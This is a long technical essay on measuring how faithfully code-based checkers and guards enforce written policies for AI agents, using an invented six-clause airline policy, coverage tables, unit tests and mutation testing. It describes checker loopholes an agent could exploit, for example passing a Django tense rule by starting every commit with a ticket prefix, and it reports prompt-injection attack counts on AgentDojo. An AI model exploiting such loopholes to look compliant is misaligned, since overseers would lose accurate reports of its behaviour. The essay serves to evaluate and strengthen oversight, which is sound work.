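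Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules from the 12 projects. Of these, 989 concerned evidence that a run would produce and a program could judge, and 823 of the 989 were mandatory. They compiled checkers for all 823, which covers every mandatory rule in that group but only 47% of the rules extracted.

| Rules counted | Number | Share with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| All extracted rules | 1,759 | 47% |
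| Rules about inspectable evidence | 989 | 83% |
| Mandatory rules about inspectable evidence | 823 | 100% |

The first step removed 770 rules for four reasons. Some concerned things that the test environment never produces, such as a discussion with a reviewer. Others were subjective, or duplicated another rule. The rest applied only in circumstances that the run doesn't record, such as someone's first contribution. Only the duplicates clearly don't belong in the denominator, because an agent working on a real project could break any of the others. As a measure of how much of the written policy the program checks, 47% is therefore somewhat too low, but 100% is much too high.

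Coverage of all the extracted rules also varies widely by project, from 25% for xarray to 57% for matplotlib, although every project scores 100% on the narrowest denominator. The numerator is open to question too, because Dang and colleagues label 529 of the 823 checkers approximate. For these, the documentation leaves part of the rule open and the code tests a visible sign of it. For example, one rule is that commit messages should be in the past tense, and its checker looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of irregular forms. Counting only the 294 exact checkers would reduce coverage of the extracted rules to 17%.

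How many policies count as "checkable" also depends on what the person writing the rules knows. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,116 statements from the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. Of these, 1,361 (about 64%) were policies, and the rest described the project. 83% of the policies concerned something a program could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file, but only 26.4% of these observable policies spelled out every command, path and pattern a rule would need. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" is observable but doesn't say which command runs the tests. So a programmer with only the text could write rules for about 22% of all the policies, while one who also knew the project and the task could write them for up to 83%.

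The airline extract has the same problem. Clause 3 mentions insurance that covers the customer's reason but doesn't list the covered reasons, so a programmer has to find them elsewhere. If a developer excludes clause 6 as subjective, coverage rises from 67% to 80% (four of five). The higher figure may fairly describe what plain code can do, but the agent can still recommend a favourite flight without penalty. A coverage report should therefore give the count at every stage and list each excluded clause with the reason.

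### How finely to split the clauses

Splitting clause 3 into its four grounds, as in the first section, raises the score of the checker traced above from 67% (four of six clauses) to 78% (seven of nine), even though the code hasn't changed.

Suppose c of n clauses have a predicate. Splitting a covered clause into k covered parts changes the score from c/n to (c + k − 1)/(n + k − 1), which is higher unless the score was already 100%. Splitting an uncovered clause into k uncovered parts lowers the score to c/(n + k − 1). If clause 6 were split into separate bans on recommending flights, seats and insurance, the same checker would cover four of eight clauses, or 50%. With enough splitting, a developer could move the score close to 0% or 100%.

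A finer division can also reveal a real gap. Suppose the predicate for clause 3 recognises only the 24-hour ground and rejects every other cancellation. If the policy is divided into six clauses, clause 3 still counts as covered and the score is 67%. Dividing it into nine shows that three of the grounds have no predicate, and the score falls to 44%.

Splitting a clause can lose part of its meaning. Clause 3 permits cancellation *only* on four grounds. If someone rewrites it as four separate permissions ("the agent may cancel within 24 hours", and so on), nothing forbids cancelling in other cases.

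Winston and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They used an automated tool from Amazon to translate the airline policy into about 600 lines of logical constraints, which a language model judged to cover about 95% of the policy. Their system allows a tool call if a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, can find values under which the call is permitted. One constraint stated that a booking made within the last 24 hours can be cancelled. It didn't state that older bookings can't be, so the solver could treat cancelling an older booking as permitted. Winston and colleagues had to revise the prompts and repair the constraints by hand. A tracing table would have shown the 24-hour rule as covered both before and after the repair.

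### Weighting clauses by severity or frequency

If every clause counts equally, a wrongful cancellation matters no more than sending two tool calls at once. A developer can instead give each clause a weight and divide the weight of the covered clauses by the weight of all clauses. The numbers below are invented.

| Clause | Has a predicate | Share of conversations where it applies | Severity of a violation |
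|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirmation | Yes | 60% | 5 |
| 2. Read first | Yes | 20% | 2 |
| 3. Grounds for cancelling | Yes | 20% | 10 |
| 4. Compensation | Yes | 5% | 5 |
| 5. One call at a time | No | 100% | 1 |
| 6. Recommendations | No | 40% | 1 |

The checker's coverage is 67% when every clause counts equally. Weighted by severity, it is 22/24, or 92%. Weighted by frequency, it is 105/245, or 43%, mainly because clause 5 applies in every conversation.

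Weights can remove the effect of splitting. If the developer sets them before splitting clause 3, then divides its ten severity points among its four grounds, the score stays at 92%. But severity is a business judgment that people can disagree about. Frequency depends on how someone words the condition, even though it looks more objective. In the table, clause 4 applies when the agent gives compensation. It could equally apply whenever the customer hasn't asked for any, which might be 95% of conversations, and frequency-weighted coverage would then be 58%.

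SWE-CC illustrates how much frequency weighting can matter. Documentation rules make up 27% of its 823 rules but only about 6% of the occasions on which a rule applied to an agent using the simpler of the two software frameworks tested. Rules about contributions made with AI make up 4% of the total but about 17% of those occasions. A programmer with limited time could check far more behaviour by starting with the 37 AI rules than with the 224 documentation rules. However, the developer needs trajectories to estimate the weights, and the result depends on the tasks and agents that produced them. Frequency weighting also gives almost no weight to a rare clause, even if breaking it would be disastrous.

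### How often clauses apply

Dang and colleagues could measure frequency because each of their checkers has two parts. A precondition selects the items the rule applies to, and a postcondition tests each one. For SymPy's 71-character limit, the precondition selects every commit the agent made, and the postcondition measures the first line of each commit message. If the agent made no commits, the checker returns "inapplicable" rather than a pass. If the rule applies but the record lacks the evidence to judge it, the checker gives no verdict.

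The predicate for clause 2 in the first section returns true both when the agent obeys the clause and when it never cancels anything. A precondition that selects cancellations would separate the two cases.

Checking whether a rule applies separately from whether it is followed also makes it harder for an agent to look compliant by doing little. Dang and colleagues compare a one-line commit that triggers six rules with a fuller submission that triggers 24. The commit passes all six (100%) and the fuller submission passes 23 (96%), although the fuller submission does much more of what the project asks for. Dang and colleagues therefore report the triggering rate, the share of a project's rules that apply in a run, alongside the compliance rate.

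On average, just 24% to 25% of the project's rules applied in each run when agents knew only where to find them. Across all 8,000 runs, 304 of the 823 rules (37%) never applied. Every task was a bug fix, and many rules concern other work, such as phasing out an old function. Of the 107 rules about such specialised changes, 81 never applied. More runs of the same tasks would probably not trigger many more rules.

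A checker can also fail to return a verdict when a rule applies. For rules about code quality, the checkers returned a verdict only 27% of the times a rule applied, because the rest needed something like a type checker, which finds certain errors in code, or a run of the project's tests. The rates also depend on how accurate the preconditions are. A precondition that is too broad inflates the triggering rate, while one that is too narrow hides violations. When people reviewed a sample of the checkers, they found overly broad preconditions more often than overly narrow ones.

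Tan and colleagues found somewhat higher rates for skills. They extracted 4,283 constraints from 202 skills and ran five combinations of agent software and model on 87 tasks. They used a language model, which they had compared with human labels, to classify whether each run exercised each constraint. A constraint counted as exercised if its condition arose, whether or not the agent obeyed it. On average, the five combinations exercised between 39% and 46% of the constraints.

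These rates describe what the tasks exercise, not clause coverage, because the constraints have no predicates. They also aren't directly comparable with SWE-CC's triggering rate. Tan and colleagues counted only constraints from skills paired with the task, while Dang and colleagues counted all of a project's rules. This difference in counting could alone explain much of the gap between the rates.

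Task success is a poor guide to how much of the text the runs exercise. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 53% of its tasks and exercised 39% of the constraints, the lowest share of the five agent and model combinations. OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33% and exercised 44%. But within each combination, successful runs exercised more of the constraints than failed ones, by about ten percentage points on average.

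Neither study involved customer service, where the rates could be quite different. Clauses 1 and 5 should apply in most conversations that change a record, but a clause about an unusual kind of refund may never apply. If the developer added a column to the tracing table for the number of runs in which each clause applied, it would show which predicates the training tasks never use.

### Lessons from safety-critical software

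Requirements traceability is the practice of linking each requirement to the code and tests that address it. Tan and colleagues build their metric on this practice and on requirements-based test coverage, which measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the written requirements.

Kirner and Kandl explain that developers in civil aviation usually judge their tests by how much of the code the tests exercise. One criterion in the DO-178B standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A criterion based on code can't detect a requirement that nobody implemented, because there is no code for the tests to miss.

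In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006) defined coverage in terms of the requirements themselves. They wrote each requirement as a formula in temporal logic, which can express the order of events, and measured how thoroughly the tests exercised the formula's parts. The measure doesn't depend on how the program is written, and each test can be traced to a requirement.

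An MC/DC-style criterion requires five cases for clause 3 if each ground counts as one condition. The agent may cancel in the four cases where exactly one ground holds, but not in the fifth, where none does. These five cases are necessary whether the table lists clause 3 as one row or four. They would also expose both faults described above. The predicate that recognises only the 24-hour ground would wrongly reject three of the permitted cancellations, and a set of permissions without "only" would allow the cancellation in the fifth case.

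The method requires someone to first translate the requirements into formulas, and for a policy in ordinary English, many of the errors arise in that translation. *Requirements coverage as an adequacy measure for conformance testing* proposes measuring coverage of the requirements instead of, or in addition to, coverage of the system model, a formal description of how the software should behave.

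In software testing, a test can run code without checking that its result is correct. Whatever decides whether a result is correct is called an oracle, so a policy checker is a kind of oracle. According to the survey *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022), a major limitation of code coverage is that it does not measure how many oracles a set of tests has or how good they are. One remedy, checked coverage, counts a statement only if it contributes to a result that an oracle checks. For safety-critical systems, Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues argue in *Are We There Yet?* (2015) that even this is not enough, and that developers should also ask how much of the oracle the tests exercise. The triggering rate is a simple measure of this for a policy checker.

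The requirements may also be incomplete. In *Assessing Requirements Quality Through Requirements Coverage*, Rajan, Heimdahl and Woodham check for this by measuring how much of the requirements and how much of the system model the same tests cover. If the tests cover the requirements well but exercise little of the model, the system probably has behaviour that the requirements don't describe. A tracing table can't reveal such behaviour, because it has rows only for written requirements. A developer could make a similar comparison for a customer-service agent by listing its write tools and looking for any that no clause restricts.

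## How can one tell whether a predicate says what its clause says?

A tracing table shows that a clause has a predicate, but the predicate may test the wrong thing. A predicate is faithful if it rejects a trajectory exactly when the clause applies and the agent broke it. The table below gives four common faults, with examples based on the six-clause airline extract.

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
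| Too weak | The predicate for clause 1 accepts a "yes" to any earlier question | Missed violations |
| Too strong | The predicate for clause 3 rejects every cancellation | False alarms |
| Wrong tool | The predicate for clause 2 guards the lookup tool, so the agent can't read a reservation until it has read it | The agent can never cancel |
| Never fires | The predicate for clause 4 examines only calls that contain a reservation number, and calls that issue certificates don't contain one | Missed violations |

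All four faulty predicates would fill their rows in the tracing table. The predicate that rejects every cancellation would even have a perfect detection rate for clause 3, although an agent trained on it would learn to refuse customers who are entitled to cancel.

### Comparing rules with the tools

A developer can find some of these faults before anyone runs a conversation. In NOMOS, the policy compiler built by Yu and colleagues, each rule consists of a condition, the tools it guards, its type (precondition or prohibition) and the policy sentence behind it. The condition must come from a fixed list of 34. For each condition, a person has recorded which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads. The compiler can then compare a proposed rule with the tools' published parameters, without a language model or a theorem prover. It makes these changes:

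- If the agent has to call a tool to satisfy the rule, the rule stops guarding that tool.
- A rule about confirmation stops guarding tools that only read.
- If a tool doesn't accept the argument that the condition reads, the rule stops guarding it.
- If no tool in the domain can satisfy the condition, the compiler rejects the rule.
- If a rule guards "all tools" and the compiler can't narrow it down, the compiler rejects it.

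The first change prevented a serious failure in the retail domain. The policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, and the language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Two of the blocked tools were the lookups that authenticate customers, by email or by name and postcode, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone or used any tool. In the airline domain, a confirmation rule covered eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed the customer's permission to check a flight's status.

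Few of the proposed rules reached the final set:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed by the language model | 79 | 53 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rejected | 27 | 3 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

These figures understate the model's reliability. It read each policy five times, so most of the losses are repeats of the same rule. A better measure is the number of proposals with a structural defect, meaning that the rule names real tools but can't work as written. The airline had 29 of these (37%) and the shop had 7 (13%), and the compiler repaired some of them.

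Yu and colleagues also ran the compiler on a separate set of proposals with all the checks switched off. Eight of the 14 airline rules it produced and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. With the checks on, every rule could work, but this is nearly guaranteed because the grading program tested for the same defects as the checks. A much larger model made similar mistakes. Six of its 91 proposals read an argument that the tool doesn't accept. One of its finished rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer authenticated, but the airline domain has no authentication tool.

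The compiler examines rules one at a time, so it can't detect when two rules that work alone block each other. It also can't detect a rule that names the right tool and condition but misstates the clause. For example, the airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy reservation but allows changing the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both changes because the same tool makes them, yet it passed every structural check.

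The hand-written reference rules contained the same misreading of the clause, so the two sets of rules agreed on these cabin changes. This weakens the first section's result that the compiled airline rules never refused a write that the reference rules allow. Of the 234 airline writes that the reference rules counted as violations, 10 were cabin changes that broke no other encoded clause.

### Rules that never fire

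Model checking tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a formula. A formula can hold vacuously, as "every request eventually gets a reply" does for a system that never receives a request. To detect this, a model checker can replace part of the formula with something impossible and test it again. If the formula still holds, the replaced part made no difference.

Clause 2 can be written as "whenever the agent cancels a reservation, it has already read that reservation". Replacing the second half with "false" gives a formula that holds only if the agent never cancels anything. If this formula also holds on every recorded trajectory, the recordings contain no evidence that the agent obeys clause 2.

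The same test works on the code. A developer can temporarily make the first section's predicate for clause 2 return false at every cancellation it recognises. If the altered predicate still returns true on every recording, either no agent cancelled anything or the predicate doesn't recognise cancellations. The developer can search the raw logs for the cancellation tool to find out which. If no agent cancelled, the developer needs an invented trajectory with a violation to find out whether the predicate can detect one.

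Some tools look for vacuous rules automatically. Yu and colleagues mention one such check in the analyser for Cedar, a language for access rules. In their own work on the AgentDojo security benchmark, they also found rules that never fired. A prohibition that checked a call's "recipient" argument let through every call to a tool that had a different name for that argument. The compiler now looks for such rules and, where it can, replaces their condition with a broader one that reads the argument the tool does have.

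On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, this repair to a rule that had never fired reduced the number of attacks that succeeded through a tool call from 15 of 105 to none. Success on tasks without an attack also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. The new condition is too strong because it rejects any target the user didn't name, and much legitimate work in those tasks involves targets that the agent finds by reading.

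A single call can also pass a rule vacuously because a value is missing. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo policy, one rule requires every destination of an outgoing message to come from a trusted source. If the destination field is empty, there is nothing to test and the call passes. A second rule closes this gap by blocking such calls when the agent has read untrusted content.

### Testing predicates on invented cases

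A unit test runs code on a small invented input for which the correct result is known. Dang and colleagues compiled the contribution rules of 12 software projects into checkers and required three kinds of unit test for each checker: one where the agent follows the rule, one where it breaks the rule, and one where the rule doesn't apply. A language model wrote the checkers and revised any that failed. Of the 823 checkers, 767 have all three kinds of test. Most of the others concern evidence that the record doesn't contain or an action that only a human contributor can take.

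Three tests are enough to expose a predicate that gives the same verdict on everything, but clause 3 needs more. The first three cases in the table below are the minimum, and each of the others exposes a fault described earlier.

| Invented case | Correct verdict | Faulty predicate it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels an economy booking made 3 hours ago | Pass | Rejects every cancellation |
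| Agent cancels an uninsured economy booking made a week ago | Reject | Never fires |
| Agent cancels nothing | Does not apply | Treats other calls as cancellations |
| Agent cancels an insured economy booking made a week ago because the customer is ill | Pass | Recognises only the 24-hour ground |
| Agent cancels an ineligible booking for a customer who also has a business-class booking | Reject | Accepts a ground from the wrong reservation |
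| Agent cancels a business-class booking for a customer who gives no reason | Pass | Demands a reason from everyone |

The last three are easy to write once someone has thought of the mistake. It is harder to find cases for mistakes nobody has thought of, as one of Dang and colleagues' checkers shows. In Django, the first line of a commit message should be in the past tense and end with a period. The checker accepts the tense if either the first word or the first word after Django's ticket prefix ("Fixed #123") is in the past tense. Because "Fixed" is in the past tense, a message such as "Fixed #123 -- Add a field." passes. The checker's five tests include one for a missing period and one for a verb in the wrong tense, but none combines the prefix with a verb in the wrong tense.

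Dang and colleagues found the error by comparing the checker's verdicts with a reader's on 3,661 real commits. The two disagreed on 14, and the error caused 13 of those disagreements. So the checker is accurate on the commits these agents wrote, but an agent trained against it could ignore the tense rule by starting every message with the prefix. After the tests and revisions, two software engineers also reviewed 150 checkers from the whole collection and accepted 87%.

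#### Tests written by the model that writes the code

Zwerdling and colleagues use tests to produce the predicates. In the first stage of their system, ToolGuard, a language model links passages of the policy to tools and writes examples of calls that obey or break each passage. In the second, a model turns the examples into tests, writes guard code and revises it until it passes the tests or the attempts run out. The tests include invented replies from other tools, so a test of a rule about seat availability can have the flight lookup report two free seats when the customer wants three.

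If the model misreads a passage, it can make the same mistake in both the examples and the code, and the code will then pass its tests. If it overlooks a passage, it will write neither code nor tests for it. Overlooking passages is a risk because even GPT-4o, the best model at linking passages to tools, found on average 77% of the passages that people had linked to each tool.

Zwerdling and colleagues therefore scored the finished guards on 61 separate tests that one of them wrote by hand and another reviewed. Of these, 25 were calls that the policy permits and 36 were violations. GPT-4.1 wrote the best guards. They passed 82% of the tests on average when it worked from a hand-made list of passages for each tool, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's list. With either list, results for individual tools ranged from 54% to 100%.

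An average pass rate may not show which kind of error a guard makes. A guard that rejected every call would pass all 36 violation tests, or 59% of the suite, without enforcing any clause faithfully. The generated guards failed the tests with permitted calls more often than the violation tests, which Zwerdling and colleagues attribute to coding errors that stopped a guard before it finished. A developer who wants to know about missed violations should look at the two groups of tests separately.

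### Describing the code without seeing the clause

Tracing in both directions can reveal a missing or invented rule, but not one that misstates its clause. Source-blind back-translation addresses that error. One reader, a person or a language model, sees only the code and describes in plain English what it permits and forbids. A second reader compares the description with the clause. The first reader must not see the clause, because someone who knows what the code is supposed to do can easily read that meaning into it.

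This test would work well on SASY's guard for clause 2, which accepts any earlier lookup that returned an insurance field. A blind description of the guard might read, "The agent may cancel any reservation once it has looked up insurance information for at least one reservation." Comparing this description with the clause shows that the guard is too weak.

A description can also show where code tests a sign of compliance instead of compliance itself. The scikit-learn project requires contributors to list outdated functions in its reference guide. Dang and colleagues' checker tests whether a contribution that marks a function as outdated also edits the list, but not whether the contributor added the right function. An accurate description would make this obvious. Dang and colleagues similarly require each approximate checker to carry a note on what it tests and how it can err.

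The describer needs to see the code that defines each condition as well as the rule that uses it, preferably with descriptive names replaced by neutral ones. If a rule uses a condition called `ReservationRetrieved`, a describer who sees only the rule will probably write that the agent must have retrieved the reservation, even if the condition's code checks something else.

The second reader can also overlook a difference. In Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE, back-translation did not catch the unwanted requirement for a cancellation reason, perhaps because "The customer must give a reason for cancelling" sounds close enough to a clause that mentions reasons. It helps to have the second reader look for a specific trajectory on which the description and the clause give different verdicts, such as one where a business-class customer gives no reason. The developer can then add that trajectory to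 the unit tests. Sometimes the two readers will disagree because the policy is ambiguous, and then the business has to decide what it meant.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Invented cases and descriptions both depend on someone's idea of what customers and agents do. Yu and colleagues also replay their rules over recorded conversations of an unguarded agent. For each rule and tool, they count how many calls in successful runs the rule would have refused. If a rule would have refused nearly all of them, it probably forbids something the job requires.

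An error in the telephone-company domain led to this test. The policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule against sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests (95.9%) in the recordings of successful runs. The compiler had applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended line. There it refused none of 44 calls, so removing the rule from both tools would have lost a useful restriction.

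Yu and colleagues flag a combination for repair when it refuses at least 90% of the calls. None of the airline or retail rules reached this threshold, but the rule against changing basic-economy reservations was still faulty. It accounted for 15 refusals in successful airline runs, all of them cabin changes, and its refusal rate stayed well below 90%. The confirmation requirement for new bookings refused 5 of 6 calls (83.3%). Most confirmation refusals occurred because the agent had reused one "yes" for several writes, which the stricter reading of clause 1 forbids. A threshold of 80% would therefore have flagged the confirmation requirement, which was working correctly, and still missed the basic-economy rule.

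#### When the recordings contain only violations

A developer could have a judge label every recorded decision, then keep the predicates that agree with all the labels. This works only if the recordings contain the cases on which the candidate predicates differ. Suppose they contain three cancellations, all ineligible. A correct predicate and one that rejects every cancellation would both agree with the judge on all three.

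The difference appears on new tasks. In the invented example below, the agent would complete all 12 tasks if nothing wrongly blocked it. Six tasks involve no permitted cancellation, three require the agent to cancel a booking made within the past 24 hours, and three require it to cancel for another permitted reason.

| Predicate for clause 3 | Agreement on the recordings | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
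| Tests all four grounds | 3 of 3 | 12 of 12 |
| Recognises only the 24-hour ground | 3 of 3 | 9 of 12 |
| Rejects every cancellation | 3 of 3 | 6 of 12 |

Perfect agreement on three cases is weak evidence even when the cases are a random sample. If a share e of attempted cancellations is eligible, the probability that n independent ones are all ineligible is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.4 and n = 3, this is 0.22, so a predicate that rejects every cancellation would show perfect agreement about one time in five. A developer would need 6 cancellations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one eligible case, or 29 if only a tenth were eligible.

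To find a narrower fault, the developer needs a case in which it changes the verdict. The mistaken requirement that customers give a reason changes the verdict only if a customer is eligible on some other ground and gives no reason. Thousands of recordings could lack such a customer, but one invented case would expose the fault.

### Dropping predicates that fire too often

Some developers use the firing rate alone to decide which predicates to keep. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that checks an agent's proposed tool calls before they take effect. A language model compiles the policy into code that checks facts in the database, and into yes/no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user explicitly confirmed a cancellation. A separate model answers the questions with probabilities, and JevAct treats an answer as a violation only when that model is at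 least 95% confident.

Before using the questions, JevAct's developers ran them on logged calls. They dropped any question whose answer indicated a violation on more than 10% of the calls to its tool, reasoning that "real violations are rare". This removed 17 of the 86 questions for the airline and 5 of the 75 for the telephone company. JevAct treats a dropped question as though the agent had complied.

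The firing rate mixes correct and incorrect reports. Let v be the share of calls that break the clause, d the share of those that the question detects, and f the share of compliant calls that it wrongly reports. The question fires on a share v × d + (1 − v) × f of all calls. With invented numbers, the filter can make the wrong decision in both directions:

| | v | d | f | Firing rate | Share of reports that are correct | 10% filter |
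|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good question, common violation | 30% | 50% | 1% | 15.7% | 96% | Drops it |
| Poor question, rare violation | 1% | 50% | 8% | 8.4% | 6% | Keeps it |

Violations are not always rare. Yu and colleagues' unguarded agent broke the airline policy in more than a third of its writes, even under the lenient reading of clause 1, so an accurate question about confirmation could easily exceed the 10% limit on that agent's logs. The strongest models break the rules less often, which makes the assumption that violations are rare more reasonable for them. But *Think Before You Act* doesn't report how many of the 17 dropped airline questions were faulty, so the filter may have removed good ones.

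The repair step for JevAct's code is also one-sided. A language model receives up to 16 logged calls that the code reported as violations and corrects any mistakes it finds in the code. On held-out airline tasks, this reduced false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct writes. The model never receives calls that the code passed, so it has no examples of missed violations.

With the filtered questions, the answering model flagged 32 of 101 incorrect airline writes and 2 of 159 correct ones. The filter is probably not the main reason for the low detection rate, because 42 of the incorrect writes were wrong for the customer's request but allowed by the policy, so they broke none of the rules in the compiled questions. The test doesn't measure how many more violations the model would have flagged with the dropped questions.

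For the telephone company, JevAct also has a checklist of steps the agent should try before transferring the customer. The developers looked only at transfers in conversations that ended successfully, and dropped a step if the checklist reported it missing in more than 5% of those transfers. This is closer to the replay test, because a successful run is some evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. But there were only 36 such transfers, so two reports were enough to remove a step. The seven steps removed included checking for airplane mode and for overdue bills.

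It is safer to use the firing rate to decide which predicates a person should examine first. Someone can read 20 of the flagged calls and find out whether the predicate is wrong or the agent often breaks the clause. If the developer drops the predicate, they also have to update the tracing table, or it will still count the clause as covered when nothing enforces it.

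## How many deliberately planted violations does a checker catch?

To test a whole checker, a developer can take trajectories that obey the policy, change each one so that it breaks a chosen clause, and count how many of the changed versions the checker rejects. Because the developer creates the violations, a clause that agents rarely break can have as many test cases as any other. The method adapts mutation testing, which software engineers have used for about fifty years to evaluate a program's tests.

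### Mutation testing in software

A mutation-testing tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault in each, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and the rule that produces it is a mutation operator. The developer runs the program's tests on every mutant. If any test's result differs from its result on the original program, the tests have killed that mutant. A surviving mutant points to behaviour that the tests may not check.

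Sometimes a mutant survives because the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour. For example, if x is always a whole number, replacing "x > 5" with "x ≥ 6" makes no difference. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so the mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number that aren't equivalent.

Martin and Xie (2007), in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, applied the idea to formal policies that specify who may read or change which files. Their 11 operators made changes such as turning a "permit" rule into a "deny" rule. The tests were access requests, and a request killed a mutant if the altered policy produced a different decision from the original.

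Two sets of requests can both exercise every rule in a policy, yet one can detect far fewer faults. For one policy, 50 random requests exercised every rule and killed 32 of 64 mutants. Two of those requests were enough to exercise every rule but killed only 20. Both ratios may be too low, because Martin and Xie divided by all the mutants and their tool couldn't identify every equivalent one. This doesn't affect the difference in the number of mutants killed.

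### Changing the trajectory or changing the checker

Mutating a correct trajectory to test a checker is like mutating a program to test its test suite. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) used this method to audit the programs that grade agents on those two benchmarks.

A developer can also mutate the checker's own code, but the score then measures the checker's tests. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, did this with a program that verifies files of evidence about AI agents and had 112 statements that could reject a file. Hill disabled them one at a time and reran all the tests each time. In 75 cases, every test still passed. The equivalent for a policy checker would be to delete the predicate for clause 4 and see whether any test fails. If none does, the predicate could stop working without anyone noticing.

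Hill also found that fixing known loopholes and adding tests for them barely improved detection. After four such fixes, the tests caught the deletion of 39 out of 119 refusal statements, compared with 37 out of 112 before. Writing a test for each statement whose deletion the tests had missed raised the number to 112 out of 119.

Both kinds of mutation can be useful in the same project. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 222 tasks from agent benchmarks, including τ²-bench, to test how well language models write checkers. Before using a task, they altered one check in its existing checker and required the verdict to change on at least one of their test cases, which showed that the test cases were sensitive to that check. They then graded the models' checkers on these test cases, many of which were altered versions of correct solutions.

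### From a correct trajectory to a scored mutant

For an operator policy, the procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a trajectory that obeys the whole policy and that the checker passes.
2. Choose a clause that applies in it, and an operator that should break that clause.
3. Reset the simulated database and replay the edited tool calls, so that the tool results come from the environment.
4. Confirm that the edited trajectory breaks the clause, using evidence that doesn't depend on the checker.
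5. Run the checker on the edited trajectory and record which predicates return false.
6. Count the confirmed mutants and the rejections separately for each clause.

The table lists eight operators for the six-clause airline extract. The last column describes cases where the edit is harmless, so the result is the counterpart of an equivalent mutant.

| Operator | Edit to a correct trajectory | Clause it should break | Harmless if... |
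|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a step | Delete the lookup before a cancellation | 2 | the agent had already read that reservation |
| Reorder | Move a write ahead of the customer's "yes" | 1 | the customer had also agreed earlier |
| Cross a threshold | Change the age of the booking from 23 hours to 25 | 3 | another ground applies, such as business class |
| Change an argument | Book a different flight from the one the customer confirmed | 1 | the customer had agreed to either flight |
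| Repeat a write | Issue a compensation certificate twice | 4 | the tool ignores the second call |
| Add an unrequested change | Add a checked bag while changing a flight | 1 | the reservation already has that many bags |
| Alter a message | Add a sentence in favour of one of the flights | 6 | the sentence only states a fact, such as the price |
| Merge two steps | Send two lookups in the same turn | 5 | (never) |

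The threshold operator edits the starting database, while the others edit what the agent does. An operator can break more than one clause. If the agent reads one reservation and cancels another, it breaks clause 2 and also clause 1, because the customer agreed to a different cancellation. A checker with no predicate for clause 2 could still reject this mutant for breaking clause 1, so step 5 records the individual predicates.

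Tying each operator to one check makes it easier to find the fault when a mutant survives. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that turns written access policies into a graph of permissions and then runs several checks on the graph. Its developers wrote eight operators, most of which target a single check each, and generated 30 mutants per operator for each dataset. The mutants exposed a gap in the checks that the developers had not noticed before release.

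#### Replaying the edited conversation

Step 3 prevents the record from contradicting itself. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where a scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, and then issues a refund or passes the case on. A program edits one step of the script and replays the calls from a fresh start. If the edit makes the agent look up a product that doesn't exist, the lookup fails and the record shows the failure.

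Messages are harder to replay, because a different action could lead to a different conversation. Mohammadi kept the agent's final reply fixed for most edits, so in 75 mutants the agent refunded the wrong amount but told the customer the right one. When Mohammadi ran a real agent, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A checker that compares refunds with replies would reject the 75 mutants because of a mismatch that real agents might not produce.

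#### Confirming the violation

In step 4, the developer mustn't use the predicate under test to decide which mutants are violations, or the score would always be 100%.

A separate database query may be enough for clauses about the final outcome. Abrich checked the simulated apps' counts of the records each run had added, changed or removed. The evidence for clauses 1, 2, 5 and 6 has to come from the order of events and the messages. A person might note, for example, that the cancellation is the ninth event and that none of the first eight returned the reservation. This note works like a witness in software testing, which is a concrete input on which the mutant provably fails.

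### Calculating the score

Suppose a developer edits 40 airline trajectories, intending each edit to violate the policy. Six of the edited trajectories still comply, and the checker rejects 27 of the other 34. The mutation score is 27/34, or 79%. Dividing by all 40 would give 68%, but that would count the checker's correct acceptance of the six compliant trajectories as failures. In this example, the scores for individual clauses differ from the overall score.

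| Clause | Planted | Still compliant | Confirmed violations | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirmation | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| 2. Read first | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 3. Grounds for cancelling | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 4. Compensation | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 5. One call at a time | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 6. Recommendations | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 40 | 6 | 34 | 27 | 79% |

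The checker never detects a subjective recommendation. The developer could raise the total score without improving the checker by adding thirty more confirmed violations of clause 1. If the checker rejected all thirty, the score would rise to 57/64, or 89%, while the score for clause 6 would still be zero.

Mohammadi's results for a program with eight rules show the same pattern. The program rejected all 50 mutants in each of four fault types and none in the other two, or 200 out of 300 (67%). In one of the missed types, the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, and no rule covered the required sequence of lookups. In the other, the agent added an invented promise to its reply, and no rule checked the reply.

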